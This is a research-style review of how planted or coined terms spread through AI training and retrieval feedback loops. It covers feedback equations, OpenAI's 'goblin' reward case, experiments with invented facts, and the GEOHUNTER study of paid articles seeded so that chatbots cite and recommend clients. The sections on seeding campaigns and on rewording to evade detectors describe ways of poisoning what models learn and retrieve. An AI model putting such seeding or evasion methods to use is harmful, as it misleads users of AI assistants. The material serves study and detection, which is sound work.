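Riis's second theorem compares two rules for publishing. Under the descriptive rule, writers may think ahead as much as they like but publish whatever is typical of the existing text. Over time, the corpus loses every pattern longer than the stretch of words the model can take into account, and thinking ahead no longer helps. Under the normative rule, writers publish text that meets a standard, such as a valid proof or a program that passes its tests. If the standard requires those longer patterns, the corpus can keep them indefinitely.

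Riis illustrated this with an artificial language of five symbols and a model that used three-symbol sequences. He measured how much of the structure in five-symbol sequences the model couldn't reproduce. After 40 generations, this was below 0.00001 bits under the descriptive rule and 2.57 bits under the normative one, out of a possible 4.64. But in the normative run, most of the new text came from a fixed target chosen in advance. The experiment therefore shows that a constant outside standard can preserve a pattern, but not whether real editors provide one.

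A selection standard helps a planted term spread only if the term meets it. A fact-checker would reject the claim that bixonimania is a real disease, however well written the article, while a site that rewards novelty might publish the claim because it is new. Riis also warns that in ordinary prose, which has no equivalent of a proof checker, selection may reinforce existing social or editorial preferences.

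In another experiment, on Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis's filter favoured words that let the model continue for several more steps without falling back on a shorter context, and the text became more repetitive. Such a filter puts a new word at a disadvantage because few texts show what comes after it.

Guo and colleagues found some evidence that the standard used to filter text matters. They kept 70% of the passages in each generation, either at random or by quality. A larger model scored quality by testing whether it could answer questions from a passage and summarise it, and whether the passage contradicted itself. After ten generations, half of the vocabulary remained without a filter, compared with 80% with the quality filter. On their measure of how systematically sentence structure follows meaning, the random filter did no better than no filter, while the quality filter kept the score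 above its starting level. Because the larger model checked passages only against themselves, a false but consistent article about an invented disease could score well.

People's preferences are another kind of standard. According to Le, Ferbach and colleagues found in 2024 that repeated curation by any fixed score concentrates a model on the highest-scoring output. A simple case shows how quickly a term can benefit. Suppose that a model writes two answers, a reader chooses one to publish, and the next model trains on the chosen answers. If the term appears in a share p of the answers, and readers choose an answer with the term over one without it with probability s, then

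p′ = p + p(1 − p)(2s − 1)

A term rises from 1% of answers to more than half in 11 generations when s is 75%, and in about 48 when s is 55%. The rise follows an S-curve, like the one Blythe derived for words that speakers prefer.

Reader preference can increase a rare term's share, but low temperature increases only the leading term's share. When both act on a term, its starting share determines which has the larger effect. Against a single rival at a temperature of 0.8, a term that readers prefer 55% of the time keeps growing only if its share starts above about 40%. If readers prefer it 75% of the time, the threshold is about 15%. Below the threshold, the term shrinks even though readers prefer it, because it loses more share in sampling than it gains from preference.

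### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a word that became more common in commercial models because a reward favoured it. Nobody had planted the word, and the loop ran inside OpenAI's own training, not through the public web. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

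OpenAI traced much of ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problems without them.

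The reward applied only to answers in the Nerdy style, but as mentions increased in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI also found many examples of the two words in the material it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. The company describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain the words, some of those answers become training examples, and the next model writes the words more readily.

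OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. Use of the words fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used them more than GPT-5.4 did, despite never having the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins.

This is good evidence that a reward can spread a word well beyond the setting where the reward applied. It is weaker evidence about reused outputs, because OpenAI didn't train a version of GPT-5.5 without the recycled examples, so there is no way to tell how much of the increase they caused. The report also gives percentage increases but not how often the word appeared in the first place. "Goblin" is an old word that models had already learned well, so a coined word might be much harder to spread.

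### Invented facts in synthetic training text

A planted term can survive in synthetic training text only if the prompts used to produce that text lead the model to write it. If one in 100,000 prompts is about sore eyes, and the model mentions bixonimania in 60% of its answers to those prompts, only 6 in a million synthetic documents will contain the word. A developer who generates only programming exercises would lose the term completely, however well the model had learned it.

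Le tested the survival of invented facts more directly. He made up 2,000 people with random names and assigned each to one of 50 cities. He then fine-tuned OPT-125m over ten generations on mixtures of human-style sentences about where these people lived and sentences from the previous model. The 200 best-known people appeared hundreds of times in a corpus, and the 1,000 most obscure about once each.

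The table gives the share of people for whom the model named the right city, averaged over the later generations. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Fresh text in each corpus | Each generation restarted from the original weights | Each generation continued from the previous weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

A model that restarted each time but trained on fresh text alone got 55% right. Synthetic text was therefore a poor substitute for fresh text, but models that kept their weights could add new facts to those they had already learned. With research abstracts, by contrast, models that continued from earlier weights became worse at predicting rare words. Le's invented sentences were short and repetitive, which may have made the facts easier to accumulate.

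The fresh text kept repeating the facts, so the experiment didn't test what happens to a claim that somebody plants once and nobody repeats. Some runs did include something somewhat like a correction: people moved to new cities between generations, and the fresh text gave only the new address. With 30% fresh text and a 40% chance of moving between generations, models that restarted named an outdated city for 8% of people, and models that continued from earlier weights did so for 21%. The rate was at most 3% for models trained only on fresh text. A false claim about a planted term could likewise outlast its correction, especially if developers train each model from the previous one's weights.

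## When the feedback loop amplifies a term and when it dies out

Readers' preferences can make a term more common while a filter makes it rarer, so whether it spreads or dies out over many generations depends on the combined effect of all the steps. A simple equation with three inputs gives a rough estimate of that effect. The evidence for those inputs covers model output and retraining but mostly concerns biases and common words, and nobody has measured all three inputs for a single planted term.

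### One equation for the loop

Let x be the term's share of the current corpus and h its share of the text that people write. A fraction α of all new text is synthetic. The feedback gain, k, is how many times more often a model writes the term than the term occurred in its corpus. If the next corpus consists only of new text, the term's share in it is

x_next = (1 − α)h + αkx

People contribute the first part and models the second. If αk is below 1, the share settles at

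x* = (1 − α)h / (1 − αk)

Suppose 30% of new text is synthetic. With a gain of 2, αk is 0.6 and the term settles at 1.75h, so models make it 75% more common than in human text. With a gain of 4, αk is 1.2. The models' contribution grows by about 20% a generation at first, and the term would spread even if people never wrote it again.

If somebody plants a term once and no other person uses it, h is zero. With a gain of 2, the term's share shrinks by 40% a generation, and after ten generations only 0.6% of the original share is left. The term dies out even though the models write it twice as often as it occurred in their corpus, because 70% of the new text never mentions it.

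A term persists without human use only if the gain exceeds 1/α, or about 3.3 in this example. If α were 24%, the estimated AI share of web pages in August 2026, the gain would have to exceed 4.2. The gain here is the average over all the models that contribute text. If one model writes a quarter of the synthetic text with a gain of 8 and the others never use the term, the average is only 2.

### What the equation leaves out

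The gain can't stay at 4 as a term becomes common, since no term can make up more than 100% of anything. Suppose that models multiply the term's odds against its rivals by 4, and let x now be its local share. Then

k = 4 / (1 + 3x)

The gain falls from 4 when the term is rare to 1.6 when it accounts for half of all uses. With 30% synthetic text and no human use, the term stops growing at a local share of 6.7%, where the gain has fallen to 3.3, and survives as a minor variant.

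Some kinds of selection can't produce a large enough gain. When readers choose the better of two answers, the gain is at most 2, even if they always prefer the answer with the term. A gain of 2 could sustain a term by itself only if more than half of new text were synthetic.

The equation also treats human use as fixed, although people pick up words from what they read. If people write a planted term 60% as often as it occurs in the current corpus, the growth factor for a gain of 2 rises from 0.6 to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.02, so the term grows slowly instead of dying out.

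Chance also matters when a term is very rare. If each occurrence leads to a random number of new ones, a term that occurs once and has a growth factor of 1.2 still has about a 69% chance of eventually disappearing. With ten occurrences, the chance is about 2%.

If developers keep their old text and add equal batches of new text, the term's share settles at the same level as when new text replaces old, but takes much longer to reach it. With a growth factor of 1.2, the share doubles in about four generations when new text replaces old. When the old text stays, the corpus has to grow about 32-fold before the share doubles.

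### Which inputs researchers have measured

Several estimates of α exist for the web, but they count pages, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how much synthetic text remains after those companies clean a corpus. Researchers can estimate h for an old word from text that predates chatbots. For a new term, they would have to separate human text from synthetic text, which detectors do imperfectly.

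The gain is the hardest to measure because it requires counts from both the corpus and the model's output. The 28-fold rise of "delves" in medical abstracts also depends on how many abstracts chatbots edited, so it is not a measure of the gain. For biases, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) notes that studies typically find stronger effects in model output than in the training data. This suggests that gains above 1 are common for biases, but it doesn't show that they reach 3 or 4 or that coined words behave the same way.

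### When a bias stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a condition under which feedback can't push a bias beyond a fixed limit. In their set-up, a model trains on human data. Each round then adds some new examples from people and some from the latest model, and a new model trains on everything so far. Suppose that a model's output never differs from its training data by more than δ on the bias in question. Then the output always stays within

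δ / (1 − α)

of the original human data, however many rounds follow. The limit is 2δ if half of the new examples come from models and 5δ if 80% do.

The feedback equation gives the same limit if the model adds a fixed amount to the term's share instead of multiplying it. Replacing kx with x + δ makes the corpus settle at h + αδ/(1 − α) and the model's output settle δ above that.

This limit is loose for a rare term. Suppose δ is one in 100,000 words and people use a term once in a million words. With 30% synthetic text, models could end up writing it 15 times as often as people do without exceeding the limit. The theorem also assumes that δ doesn't grow with the dataset and that people keep giving the model the same kinds of input. A planted term that became famous would violate the second assumption, because people would start asking about it.

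Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on images and text. In the first experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs, and they measured bias as the share that the model labelled as dogs. After 90 rounds, this share had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when models labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when models labelled half.

The second experiment used scenes such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people in these scenes as women, a gain of about 1.3. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied half. In scenes that mostly showed men, the bias grew towards men. Here δ was so large that the theoretical limit soon passed 100% and no longer constrained the result.

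In the third, Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences, and models wrote 80% of the new completions. About 23% of the human completions were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's, a gain of about 0.6. After 13 rounds, the models' rate was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling, but it fell to 11.5% with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole.

With beam search, quotation marks also rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per completion, passing the theoretical limit, compared with a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. Beam search, much like low temperature, probably has this effect because it favors the most probable wording at the expense of the rest.

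### Later tests of feedback

Proskurina and colleagues gave their small model no new human text except the openings of biographies. Over five rounds, its score on a broad test of social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from three examples, the score peaked at 0.79 and ended at 0.71. Another measure, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences, showed no lasting rise in either case. With almost no fresh text, 1 − α is close to zero and the theorem sets no useful limit, so it is compatible with both the doubling and the partial reversal.

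Feedback can also make content rarer. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), chains of small models wrote more and more politically neutral tweets, which implies a gain below 1 for strong political statements.

Two theoretical papers treat the loop as contagion. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, borrows the basic reproduction number from the study of epidemics. Contamination with synthetic text dies out if this number is below 1 and persists if it is above 1, much like αk for a single term. Wang calculates values of 1.1, 2.6 and 6.6 for three scenarios, but these are illustrative because the inputs include rough guesses, such as how many platforms remove AI text. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) predicts that errors build up slowly at first, while most training text is still clean, and faster once they have spread among people.

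### How large a minority can change a convention

In the feedback equation, a term with a growth factor above 1 spreads from any starting share unless it dies out by chance. With conventions, by contrast, people benefit from using the same word as everyone else, so a new word may need a certain number of committed users before others switch.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used the same alternative.

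The largest minority that failed was 21% of the group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In the five groups with smaller minorities, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end, compared with between 72% and 100% in the five groups with larger minorities. In one comparison, the successful minority had only one more person than the failed one. But Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal. In their model, longer memories raise the threshold, and emotional attachment to the old convention could add resistance that the experiment didn't include.

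Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models. Each agent in a group was a copy of the same model, whose input listed the agent's last few rounds. Agents chose between the names Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. The stronger name is the one groups tended to settle on when they started with no past rounds.

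| Model | Minority needed to overturn the weaker name | Minority needed to overturn the stronger name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The range from 2% to 67% is wide partly because the tests differed. Llama 3 played in larger groups than the other models, with a memory of three rounds instead of five and three runs per condition instead of ten. These differences can't explain the gap between names within one model. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents, for example, abandoned the weaker name without any committed minority.

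Single agents had shown no clear preference between the two names, yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. Testing the model only in isolation would have missed this. Critics have argued that such results can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces what it learned in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues respond that the critics overlook how the groups behaved, including the biases that individual agents lacked.

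Newer work extends the results to larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated that 3% of a DeepSeek population could replace one convention with another, but the reverse would take more than 63%. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that interacted only with their network neighbours. In the most uneven network, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections.

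None of these percentages is a threshold for a training corpus. The agents' weights never change, and each agent remembers only the most recent rounds. Agents score points for matching a partner, whereas pretraining rewards a model for predicting each next token, including the tokens of unpopular words. The committed agents always repeat their word, and the others choose between two existing names. But a planted term may have no rival, and its share of a corpus is usually far below 2%.

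Naming games are a better guide to AI agents that work together. Passaro and colleagues mention about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. In such a group, a new word could become standard without retraining.

### How long a corrected claim lasts

Models can keep repeating a claim after people have corrected it. In Le's experiment with 2,000 invented people, outdated answers became more common the more often people moved to a new city. This table shows the results when 30% of each corpus was fresh.

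| People who moved per generation | Restarted from original weights: correct | Restarted: outdated | Continued from previous weights: correct | Continued: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models that inherited their weights gave more correct answers but also more outdated ones. Fresh text helped them learn new addresses but did little to remove old ones. When 40% of people moved each generation, raising the share of fresh text from 10% to 50% increased correct answers from 9% to 46%, while outdated answers fell only from 20% to 19%.

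Le's theory gives a simple estimate for a claim that people correct once. Let φ be the chance that fresh text teaches the model the current fact, and σ the chance that synthetic text passes on what the previous model knew. The old claim then survives each generation with probability

(1 − φ)σ

If σ is 0.9 and φ is 0.3, about 10% of such claims remain after five generations. If the correction gets little attention and φ is only 0.05, 46% remain. The theory was fairly accurate for models that restarted from the original weights, but its predicted rates of outdated answers about the least-mentioned people were off by 2.5 percentage points on average, which is large next to overall rates of 1% to 10%. The theory was a poor fit for models that inherited their weights.

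A model that always states the majority view in its corpus changes more slowly than one that repeats claims in proportion to their frequency. In one of Le's simulations, where 5% of facts changed each generation, keeping the majority-view model 70% accurate took 32% fresh text, compared with 12% for the proportional model. Keeping old text in the corpus adds to the delay. If each batch contains equally many statements about a fact, a false claim that has been in ten batches remains the majority until ten more have contradicted it.

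Corrections also depend on people bothering to check. In another of Le's simulations, people could ask a model or give up 30% of the value of a right answer to find out for themselves. So many relied on the model that its accuracy settled at 70%, leaving them no better off than without it. When they could check its answers by giving up only a little, their average payoff rose from 70% to 93% of the value of a right answer. Le did not test this with real users.

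Real corrections are more complicated than new addresses, because an article that debunks bixonimania has to name it. Liu (2026) studied what happens when models rewrite disputed claims and their articles become input for the next round, without retraining (*When Generated Information Returns*). Four models wrote articles on 12 false claims, using a mixture of accurate and inaccurate sources. Comparison runs used outside material in place of the returning articles.

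By the fifth round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when earlier articles were fed back to the models, compared with 85 of 96 when they weren't. Fewer articles endorsed the claim with feedback (14, compared with 22 without it), but the models kept repeating it as something others believed. One model, Kimi, accounted for six of the seven additional articles containing the claim, so the increase may not apply to models in general.

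Liu also removed the false detail from earlier articles to see whether it would disappear from later ones. In one case, Liu removed Houston, the false location of a NASA briefing, but the next article still contained the sentence "Most community posts place the event in Houston". Across the 12 claims, these edits made almost no difference because other sources in the models' input still contained the false versions. Those sources gave the false version three times as often as the correct one, so the edits might work better where accurate accounts are more common.

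## Measurable signs that a term was seeded artificially

Seeding a term leaves measurable traces in the public record of who used it, when, and in what words, but each of these traces can also have innocent causes. The evidence covers the loop's publication step and the path through web search into chatbot answers. Nobody has tested these signs on a term that models had learned and passed on through retraining.

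### A sudden start

A term that people copy from each other spreads slowly at first, whereas a campaign can have dozens of accounts using it on the first day. When that happens, the fitted exogenous share, the part of adoption due to an outside push, is close to 100%.

Operators in Turkey used sudden bursts of bot tweets to get slogans onto Twitter's list of trending topics. According to *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), the bots posted a keyword in bulk, usually within a minute, and deleted the tweets before the keyword reached the list. Many of the tweets were random strings of Turkish words around the keyword. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019) dates the first of these attacks to June 2015 and finds that they were the dominant form by 2017.

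The sign is easy to miss in later data. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023) covers 418 of these hashtags that trended in July 2019. They appeared in more than 3 million tweets from over 790,000 users, many of whom were presumably real people who had seen the hashtag in the trending list. The original tweets were gone by then, so someone who counted only the surviving ones would have seen a popular hashtag.

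A sudden start can also come from news. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) covers every message from 195 public Telegram channels over six months. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the channels posted 10,201 messages about Iran or Gaza, ten times as many as on a typical day that summer. Product launches and official changes, such as the German spelling reform, also have fixed dates. A sudden start is evidence of an outside cause, but it doesn't show who was responsible or whether they hid their involvement.

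### Few authors and little variety

A campaign with few accounts has to use its term often, so the term has low social dissemination, meaning fewer people use it than its frequency would suggest. Specialist words and product names, such as "gnome" on a Linux forum, can have the same pattern.

An operator can avoid a low score by opening more accounts. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) developed a way to find such accounts by linking those that share unusual behaviour, such as posting the same images or the same sequence of hashtags. They used it to find likely coordinated groups on Twitter in five case studies, including the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency manipulation. If 60 accounts turn out to act as one, an analyst can count them as one author.

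Another sign is low linguistic dissemination, which means that the term keeps appearing beside the same words. This happens when people paste a term from a script, whereas a word that spreads naturally soon appears in many kinds of sentences. Slogans, official names and anything that most people quote from a single press release also show this pattern.

### Same-day bursts and copied titles

Coordinated accounts often post about the same thing on the same day under the same title. Independent writers sometimes do this too, though less often. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users can converge on similar behaviour without coordinating. In the Telegram data, a tenth of all forwarded messages went out within about two minutes of the original, so speed alone is a poor sign of coordination. Copied titles are common wherever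 news sites reprint agency stories.

The best baseline for judging coordination is how often the same accounts' posts would coincide by chance. To estimate this, an analyst can shift each account's posting dates by a random amount, count how often the accounts still coincide, and repeat this many times. The shifts keep each account's overall posting rhythm but remove any link between accounts. They also remove the link to real events, so a product launch that everyone covered in the same week would still look coordinated.

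### No history, or a false one

If a term refers to something real, people have usually mentioned the thing before under another name, or a few have used the term in places nobody has searched yet. An invented subject has only the pages its inventor made. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) found that hoax articles had fewer links to pages outside Wikipedia than genuine articles from the same period, probably because a hoaxer would have to create those outside pages too.

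Every new word lacks a history at first, so a missing history doesn't prove that a term was planted. An operator can also create a history by publishing a claim on one site and citing it from another. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) studied pages that had apparently been rewritten so that chatbots would cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Of the 6,663 citations it checked on these pages, 69% led to sources that had little editorial accountability or were hard for readers to inspect. The study didn't check citations on ordinary pages, so we can't tell whether 69% is unusual.

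Registration records can expose an invented history by revealing false dates, as they did for the backdated papers on Zenodo. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025) uses registration dates from Crossref to study references that somebody had slipped into papers' records to inflate citation counts. All but nine of the items that benefited had been registered within eight months in 2024.

People often upload old work, so a gap between a record's creation and publication dates does not by itself show that a term was seeded. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues, 2025) reports an average delay of one to three years between the creation of a Zenodo record and its publication, even excluding retrospective uploads. The fake papers also lacked links to a publisher's version, whereas all six genuine papers that Brzozowski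 and Chung found in the same search had them, and uploads had jumped from one or two a month to 991.

### A natural and a seeded word compared

Take an invented forum where 10,000 people write 1,000 words each in a year. Two new words appear there, and each occurs 1,200 times.

| | Natural word | Seeded word |
|---|---|---|
| New authors in each quarter | 40, 187, 414, 259 | 48, 10, 2, 0 |
| Authors over the year | 900 | 60 |
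| Different three-word sequences | 2,700 | 600 |
| Authors who used it on its busiest day | 12 of 900 | 25 of 60 |
| Titles identical to another author's | 2% | 45% |
| Uses on other sites beforehand | 25 | 0 |

If everyone used the words at the same rate, each would have about 1,131 authors. Social dissemination is therefore 0.80 for the natural word and 0.05 for the seeded one. If words of this frequency typically appear in 2,400 different three-word sequences, linguistic dissemination on a natural logarithm scale is 0.12 for the natural word and −1.39 for the seeded one.

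The Bass model, which separates outside push from copying, reproduces the first row of the table. For the natural word, a push of 0.005 a month and copying of 0.6 give an exogenous share of 4%. For the seeded word, a push of 0.5 and copying of 0.1 give 91%. But with only 60 authors, quite different values would fit almost as well.

The seeded word fails every test in the table, but so would the name of a new telescope camera if 60 hobbyists had received the same press release and some had copied its headline. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst would have to find out whether the camera exists.

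### From two purchased articles to 1,985 accounts

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, used several of these signs to map a seeding business in China, where companies pay vendors to publish promotional articles on sites that chatbots search. The researchers ordered two articles from one vendor to promote a company that didn't exist. One appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other on the news platform 360kuai. These were the only articles the researchers knew for certain were paid promotion.

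They then worked outwards from the two accounts that had published the articles. A language model picked out brand names from the accounts' other titles, and names that were specific and rare in ordinary writing went into each platform's search. This turned up more accounts, whose titles supplied more names. On a third platform, Baidu's Baijiahao, the search began with names from Bilibili. An account counted as part of the network if it had published anything since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signals:

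- It posted about two or more of the network's clients.
- One of its titles was the same as, or very similar to, another account's title about the same client.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The search found 3,755 such accounts. Tang and colleagues collected the articles of 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that they classed as paid promotion. They estimate that the search found about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts that a search by name could find.

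Most of the article labels are inferences. Only 11% of the articles had an identified client's name in the title. Half got their label from the title's format, about a third from a text classifier trained on a language model's judgements, and the rest mainly from the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but the agreement score was only 0.52 after correcting for chance.

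The accounts behave oddly. On Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, and 68% of the main group had published a promotional article as their first post. For the median smaller client, accounts shared 61.5% of their active weeks with another account posting about the same client, compared with 29.4% when the researchers shifted the dates at random. The result held when they excluded accounts that had qualified only through same-day posting, which would have made the test partly circular. Of 1,394 Bilibili articles that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, 49% did so within an hour.

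Tang and colleagues report that 14% of the articles had a near-identical title on another account, while only 0.09% of random pairs of titles on the same topic matched. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the first figure is the chance that a title matches at least one of all the others, and the second is the chance that a single pair matches. With 1,000 independent titles on a topic, a 0.09% chance per pair would give each title about a 59% chance of at least one match.

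### How good is 92.3% precision?

To test their selection rule, Tang and colleagues had an annotator judge a sample of Bilibili accounts without seeing the three signals. Of the 72 accounts with a clear verdict, 65 belonged to the network and 7 were ordinary. The rule accepted 60 of the network accounts and 5 of the ordinary ones. Its precision, the share of accepted accounts that belonged to the network, was 60 out of 65, or 92.3%.

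But a rule that accepted every account in the sample would have had a precision of 65 out of 72, or 90.3%. The high figure mostly reflects the sample, which contained only seven ordinary accounts. The actual rule wrongly accepted most of those seven, and the first signal may be part of the reason, since an honest reviewer who has written about two of the brands would meet it.

The researchers acknowledge that seven accounts are too few to measure a false alarm rate. The rule also rejected about a third of the recently active accounts found through the Bilibili searches, so it is more selective than this sample can show. The evidence of a large coordinated network is strong, but it is much less certain whether a particular account belongs to it.

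### "One king and four queens"

The researchers then asked nine AI assistants, including Baidu's Wenxin, ChatGPT and Gemini, to recommend products in categories that the network promotes. They traced the cited pages at three levels of strictness. The shares below are for the 1,580 retrievable pages that the assistants cited in answer to nine such questions.

| What counts as coming from the network | Share of cited pages |
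|---|---|
| A network account is the author | 4.5% |
| Also pages with a matching title or author name | 7.2% |
| Also any page that names the client | 20% |

The 20% is an upper limit because it includes genuine coverage of the brands. The 4.5% excludes copies on sites that the researchers didn't search, but it also includes a few genuine news reports. Without those reports, it would be 3.9%. Wenxin had the highest shares, from 18% to 38%, largely because it often cites Baidu's own publishing platform. ChatGPT's shares ranged from zero to 16%.

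The articles and answers can share distinctive phrases. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road bikes, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three attempts, with a client of the network as king. On Bilibili alone, the phrase appeared in the titles of 254 articles from 107 accounts. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. The whole campaign for this brand consisted of 1,185 articles from 188 accounts.

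It is less clear where Wenxin got the phrase. One of the pages it cited came from a network account, and another, on the car site PCauto, contained the same 2,630-character passage. The researchers couldn't tell which page had copied the other or which had supplied the claim. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The phrase may therefore be older than the campaign. If so, the network planted only the claim that its client is king.

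Assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page about it, and in 15% of the others. This association doesn't prove that the articles changed any answer, because a popular brand would have both more pages and more recommendations without any campaign. In a second set of questions about 14 other clients, brands with more paid articles were no more likely to appear in the answers. Assistants named these clients 52% of the time, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category.

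An experiment can show that seeding has an effect if nothing else could have made the product known. In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. Guerra and colleagues' invented claims provide similar evidence. Neither example shows how much the bicycle brand gained from its 1,185 articles.

### When a campaign rewords itself

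The network also moved away from ranking titles after the broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its example. Their share among the main Bilibili accounts' promotional articles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The bicycle campaign kept its rankings until the first days of September, then abruptly switched to other formats, such as articles that called other rankings misleading and gave the brand's "real" position. A detector trained on the old titles would have missed most of the new ones.

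Language models make such changes easy. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how well common signals detect campaigns that use these models. They added between 5 and 20 fake channels to real Telegram data. Each channel promoted invented stories and also published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. The table shows the chance that a fake channel scored higher than a real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

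| Signal | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posts at the same time | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 (reworded, with invented names) | 0.74–0.80 (no distinctive names) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day) |

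A shared link was also a perfect signal until the campaign left it out. The third row is somewhat reassuring for planted words, because a model can vary everything around the word but has to keep the word itself, so a detector can match it. This doesn't work for a planted claim that has no distinctive name.

Despite scoring 0.87, the detector could not pick out the quietest campaigns. In those cases, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest case, it also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. It mainly misflagged channels that relay the same sources, including 29% of those that compile open-source intelligence, and it misflagged some political groups far more than others.

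The researchers repeated the test in a simulation where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. None of the detectors worked well there, because the ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as real ones. Some simulated channels also restated the campaign's stories, which made them look like part of the campaign. If models write more of the web, similarity may become a weaker sign of seeding, although the simulation probably exaggerates the problem because one model imitated 100 channels.

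### Synthetic text is not the same as seeded text

Developers who worry about model collapse want to know how much of a corpus models wrote. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a test that needs no access to those models. It uses three measurements: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small models disagree about how predictable the text is. Synthetic text tends to score low on vocabulary and disagreement. If f is the list of measurements for a corpus, and μ and Σ are the average and the covariance of the same measurements in older human text, the score is

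s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

A high score means that the corpus is unlike the human sample, after allowing for how the three measurements normally vary together.

In tests by Myakala and colleagues, the chance that a synthetic document scored higher than a human one was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on which of four small models wrote it. Each figure comes from only 12 human and 12 synthetic documents, in two runs. When they set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms, the actual rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% across six kinds of text. A simpler way of setting the threshold gave 21% false alarms for legal, clinical and encyclopedic text, which is repetitive even when people write it. However, most of these "human" samples came from templates. Vocabulary alone also ranked contaminated corpora slightly better than the combined score did. They tested no text from repeated retraining and assumed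 that nobody was trying to evade the test.

Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, instead test whether a given text was in a model's training data. They have the model continue the text, feed the continuation back in, and repeat. The continuations tend to stay closer to the original if the text was in the training data. On Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, existing tests identified 9% to 18% of training texts on average at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding the new measurements raised this to between 21% and 25%. The rate varied widely by type of text, with about 75% for maths problems but only 5% to 7% for posts from the discussion site Hacker News.

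This method could help show that a model had trained on a particular page, much as canary strings do, but it can't show that anyone planted the page or that a model wrote it.

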